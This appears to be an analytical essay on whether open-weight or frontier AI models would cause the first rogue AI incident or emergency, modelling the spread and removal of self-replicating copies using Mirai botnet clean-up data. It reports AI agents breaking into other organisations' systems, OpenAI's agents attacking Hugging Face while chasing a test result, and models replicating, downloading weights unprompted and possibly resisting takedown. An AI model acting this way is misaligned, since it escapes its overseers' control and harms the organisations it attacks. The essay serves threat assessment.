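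Open models now seem to be above that bar too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox, which were public but hadn't yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. People told the model to do this, so the result shows only what it can do. Still, it means that frontier models no longer have a general lead in the ability to break into systems, and the next rogue break-in could come from either kind of model.

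Still higher bars, such as unprompted replication that keeps going without human help, favour the frontier less under the formula if such incidents are rare even among frontier models. If frontier models cause 0.1 incidents a year, there is a 90% chance that none occurs during a one-year lag. The head start then matters little, and open models are likelier to be first if they cause these incidents somewhat more often than frontier models do.

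But the frontier rate would probably not stay that low. In Palisade's replication test, Claude's success rate rose from 16% to 81% between two models released about three months apart. Suppose the frontier rate also starts at 0.1 a year but becomes five times as high every three months. The chance of no frontier incident during the lag is then 94% if the lag lasts four months, 70% if it lasts seven and 2% if it lasts a year.

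If the bar for what counts as a rogue incident is high, a few months' difference in how far open models lag behind frontier models can decide which kind is first. If a large open model on a rented server is enough to cause such an incident, the lag is probably four to eight months, and open models have a real chance of being first. If copies of the model have to run on ordinary home computers, the lag is closer to a year, and a frontier model will probably be first unless such incidents stay rare even as frontier models improve.

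## When a rogue open model would become an emergency

An open-weight model could cause the first rogue incident without causing an emergency. If an agent rents a second server without permission, for example, its operator can probably shut it down in an afternoon. The incident becomes an emergency only if the agent keeps spreading or does serious harm despite the usual response. Nobody can switch off every copy of an open model at once, so containment depends largely on whether people can remove copies faster than new ones appear.

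### Growth and removal

The doubling time of a population of copies is how long it would take to double if nobody removed any. The halving time is how long clean-up would take to remove half the copies if they had stopped spreading. The population grows if the doubling time is shorter than the halving time, and shrinks if it is longer. With a doubling time of T days and a halving time of H days, the number of copies after t days is

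starting number × 2^(t/T − t/H).

NDTV quotes Anthropic's researchers as expecting a replicator on household devices to have "a doubling time of days". As a guide to how it might be removed, they cite the clean-up of Mirai, the worm that spread through routers and cameras in 2016. Within 14 days, 92% of infections were gone among customers whose internet provider quarantined their connection and explained the problem, compared with 74% among customers who were told nothing.

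If 8% of infections remain after 14 days, their number has halved about every 3.8 days, a continuous removal rate of about 18% a day. If 26% remain, the halving time is 7.2 days and the rate is about 10% a day. A replicator's numbers would shrink under quarantine if they took longer than 3.8 days to double, and would shrink even if nobody told the owners if they took longer than 7.2 days.

| Doubling time without removal | With quarantine and notification | Without notification |
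|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Doubles every 1.4 days | Doubles every 1.2 days |
| 3 days | Doubles every 14 days | Doubles every 5 days |
| 5 days | Halves every 17 days | Doubles every 16 days |
| 10 days | Halves every 6 days | Halves every 26 days |

Anthropic's estimate of "days" could match any row of this table, so it doesn't show whether such a replicator would take off. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller model needed 28 to 51 hours just to set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. If each copy makes one new copy at a time, the number of copies couldn't double much faster than once a day, and finding and breaking into devices would take more time.

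Quarantine can be useful even if it only slows the growth. A replicator that doubles every three days would go from a thousand copies to a million in about a month if nobody removed any. With quarantine it would need about four and a half months, long enough for manufacturers to issue updates and internet providers to learn what to look for.

### How far the Mirai figures apply

The two percentages come from one medium-sized European internet provider. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 123 of the provider's infected customers to three groups. The provider quarantined 40 customers, limiting them to 41 approved websites, emailed another 40, and told the other 43 nothing for two weeks. The email made no measurable difference. The groups were so small that one more or one fewer infected household under quarantine would move the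 3.8-day threshold by about half a day.

Removal also slowed sharply over time. Half the infections were gone within 26 hours under quarantine and within 66 hours in the group that wasn't notified. Between the fifth and fourteenth days, the share still infected fell from 12% to 8% under quarantine and from 40% to 26% without notification, a halving time of about 15 days in both groups. The quarantine figure is only a hint, because it reflects a drop from roughly five households to three. But the pattern suggests that a slow replicator might lose most of its copies quickly and then survive for a long time in homes where nobody deals with it.

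Reinfection doesn't seem to have undone the clean-up. Only 5 of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier reappeared in the infection data over the next five months. Çetin and colleagues couldn't explain why so few did. When they connected seven vulnerable devices to the internet in a laboratory, most caught Mirai again within an hour of a restart. The 92% already allows for quick reinfection, because the researchers counted a household as clean only if they saw no sign of infection for a further three weeks.

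Mirai was unusually easy to remove because it ran in a device's memory, so a restart erased it. This probably explains many of the recoveries among customers who had heard nothing. An AI replicator would have to store gigabytes of weights, and on a device with permanent storage those files could survive a restart. If the replicator also started again automatically, far fewer infections would disappear by accident. Quarantine might lose less of its effectiveness, because around 40% of quarantined customers disconnected a device, which would stop an AI copy too. About a third ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera.

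Infections disappeared much more slowly from the same provider's business network, where it sent no warnings. Only 58% had gone after two weeks, perhaps because businesses leave their equipment on. At that rate, infections halve about every 11 days, so a replicator that doubled every ten days would shrink in homes but grow slowly in offices. Few internet providers had a quarantine system at the time of the study, since it costs money and annoys customers.

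A provider also has to know about an infection before it can act. This one relied on daily reports from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks compromised machines, and on a typical day those reports covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see by other means. The 92% therefore applies only to infections the provider had noticed. If a provider noticed half of all infections and the rest cleared up at the slower rate, 17% would remain after two weeks, and a replicator could grow as long as it doubled at least every 5.5 days.

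Mirai was detectable because it constantly scanned the internet for new victims. A replicator that searched less would still have to move its weights. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic expects defenders to notice multi-gigabyte transfers and traffic between machines that don't normally communicate. A replicator would have to spread more slowly to hide this activity, perhaps too slowly to outpace routine removal.

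Dividing a model among several devices also makes it fragile. In Anthropic's test, one copy of a model ran on fifteen television boxes. If a copy needs all fifteen, and people clean each one independently at the quarantine rate, half the copies will lose at least one box within about six hours. A replicator could keep spare boxes ready, but having to take over more devices for each copy would slow its growth.

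None of this applies to a replicator that runs on powerful servers. Each copy in Palisade's chain of four machines took less than an hour, so clean-up that takes days would hardly slow the spread. The replicator would probably run out of vulnerable machines with suitable chips first. We can't use the Mirai data to estimate how fast people would remove it, because almost 88% of those infections were on home broadband and only 0.2% were at hosting companies. People have more reason to monitor expensive servers than televisions. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less impressive results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

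### Defending with stronger models

People who are relaxed about open models expect defenders to have better models. An AI control researcher made this argument online in early 2025, replying to the writer who had raised the four objections to relying on the frontier's head start. The researcher thought it better for some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, to control their models even if others ran misaligned models without safeguards. The researcher argued that the controlled models could defend against attacks from the misaligned ones and outcompete them for resources and in research.

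Defenders could use a stronger model to find and fix the flaws a self-replicating model was likely to exploit, or to study a captured copy and learn how to recognise others. They would also have far more computing power, since even two million hijacked household devices would match only about 40 data-centre chips. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, sceptics had argued before Anthropic published its experiments that models would be too big to move around efficiently and could not get enough computing power to operate independently.

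Some evidence suggests that the strongest models have mostly stayed out of attackers' hands. The cases in Anthropic's September threat report (2026) involved malicious use of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none involved the more capable Fable or Mythos. However, a company can count only the misuse it detects. An advantage in computing power also matters less for harms that need little of it. An agent can write instructions for a weapon, or break into one badly protected hospital, with a few hours' use of a single server.

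The argument is weakest on how long it takes to put a defence in place. The Next Web reports Henry Papadatos of SaferAI as saying that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A defender's model may find a flaw months before any open model does, but somebody still has to install the fix, and many cheap devices never get one. Publishing a fix can even help attackers. GLM 5.3, for example, turned recent Firefox patches into working attacks. Michael Bailey, the worm researcher, told Engadget that the right response to AI worms is still mostly patching, isolating devices and using good passwords. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on such devices, but people will keep using older devices for years.

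Defenders also don't always use the strongest models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its defence against the July attack by OpenAI's agents. A company under attack has good reasons to choose an open model, because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to prepare one, and Anthropic has deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests. A victim can't wait for a provider to approve an exemption while an attacker is inside its systems. Unless defenders have arranged access in advance, their head start is therefore shorter than the lag between open and frontier models suggests.

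The case also shows that a weaker model can help defend against a stronger one. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, and one successful defence by a company full of machine-learning engineers is a poor guide to how well a hospital would defend itself. But if an open model can help against OpenAI's research model, a frontier model should help at least as much against a rogue open one.

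All of this assumes that the stronger models are under control, but in July they were the attackers. If defenders can't trust frontier models with access to the networks those models are supposed to protect, they will have to limit what the models can do there and will lose some of their advantage.

### Replicators that nobody quite removes

Containment might keep a replicator small for years without eliminating it. After more than four years of measurements, van Eeten and Hernandez Ganan still counted Mirai variants among the dominant malware families on household devices in 2021 (*Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*). Çetin and colleagues report that earlier research on Conficker, a worm that infected ordinary computers, found no clear effect from national clean-up campaigns.

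Kimwolf, a botnet of television boxes, is a more recent example. TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices* reports that unknown parties took down its control servers' domains at least three times in December 2025. Its operators responded by moving to an addressing system based on the Ethereum blockchain, which is harder to disrupt. A rogue replicator would have to make such repairs without human operators, but if it carried its own model, it might have no control servers to attack. According to NDTV, Anthropic's researchers recommend preparing for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

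A small population of rogue models could become an emergency if it grew more capable. Its survival alone wouldn't be one, and people already live with large criminal botnets. Engadget reports Bailey's view that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to vary its behaviour as some worms do, which Anthropic didn't test. Downloading a better model would be much easier. In Palisade's experiment, agents sometimes downloaded weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. A surviving population could do the same whenever a developer published a stronger model that fitted its hardware. It would then stay a roughly constant distance behind the frontier, while many of the devices around it never received an update.

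This is a reason to remove even harmless replicators early. It also means a growth calculation may no longer hold a month later. A population that shrinks slowly because its doubling time is eight days could start to grow if a new model cut the doubling time to six days.

### More capability or no off switch

An incident involving a weaker model isn't necessarily less harmful, since large numbers of simple devices can do a lot of damage. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, which used no AI, disrupted Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites. Engadget recounts that this cut off many users in the United States and Europe from Amazon, PayPal and other services. TechRadar reports that a 2025 attack by Aisuru, a botnet from the same group as Kimwolf, reached 29.7 terabits a second. A rogue replicator on the same devices would have similar bandwidth.

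However, people chose the targets in those attacks. A replicator that aimed only to finish a task or keep running would have no obvious reason to take a website offline. It might have a reason if it tried to resist removal, and The Korea Times reports that Anthropic raised the possibility of AI botnets resisting takedowns.

| Rogue agent | Capability | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model on its developer's servers | Highest | The developer, once it notices |
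| Frontier model running on stolen weights | Highest | Owners of the large servers it needs |
| Large open model on rented or hijacked servers | Some months behind | The owner of each server |
| Small open model on household devices | Up to a year or more behind | Device owners and their internet providers |

Total harm depends on how much damage an agent does each day and how many days it runs. A frontier agent that does ten times as much damage a day as an open model, but is brought under control after nine days, does as much harm as the open model does in ninety. If the harm is stolen computing power or small frauds, the open model could easily turn out worse. But whether an incident is an emergency depends more on how severe the harm is at its peak. A frontier agent that disabled a power grid for one day would cause an emergency, while slow open models running on a million televisions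 might not.

A developer's ability to stop its own agent is also of limited use, because the developer has to notice the problem first. Anthropic identified its January incident only in August, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with Hugging Face. An agent that could do serious damage in an afternoon would have finished long before either company reacted. Being able to shut an agent down limits how long a frontier incident can last and whether it can spread, but protects much less against sudden harm.

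A frontier model that copied its weights out of its developer's control would be highly capable and have no central off switch. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, warned in comments reported by Futurism that the world is fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. A model with several trillion parameters would need large servers, whose owners can switch them off. This makes his scenario less likely with a frontier model than with a smaller open one, but the frontier case would be much worse.

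### What becomes of the frontier-first view

The case that an open-weight model caused the first rogue incident depends on counting minor events. A cheap open model may well have been the first to do something unapproved on its owner's machine, but on the available record, frontier models were the first to break into other organisations' systems.

The argument that the first rogue incidents will come from open-weight models is strongest for self-sustaining replication. A copy that doesn't depend on anyone's service needs weights it can take with it, and for now those would almost certainly be open. Even if a frontier agent started the process, it would probably spread an open model instead of its own weights. But a person could easily have ordered the replication, in which case it would begin as misuse rather than as a rogue incident.

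The first emergency is still slightly more likely to come from a frontier system than from an open model. To cause one, an open model would have to complete the whole replication process on hardware that is common enough, spread faster than people could remove its copies, and then do more harm than using up electricity. In Anthropic's tests, small models couldn't reliably do even the first of these. A frontier agent needs only enough access and a few unsupervised hours. OpenAI's agents had both in July, but they were looking for a way to pass a test, and Hugging Face could deal with the damage by ordinary means.

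That judgement would change if a small open model could spread through household devices with a doubling time of less than about four days. Quarantine at the rate in the Mirai study would not be enough to contain it, and most internet providers may not achieve even that rate. An emergency could then begin with a model well behind the frontier, and the model's developer would have no way to stop it.
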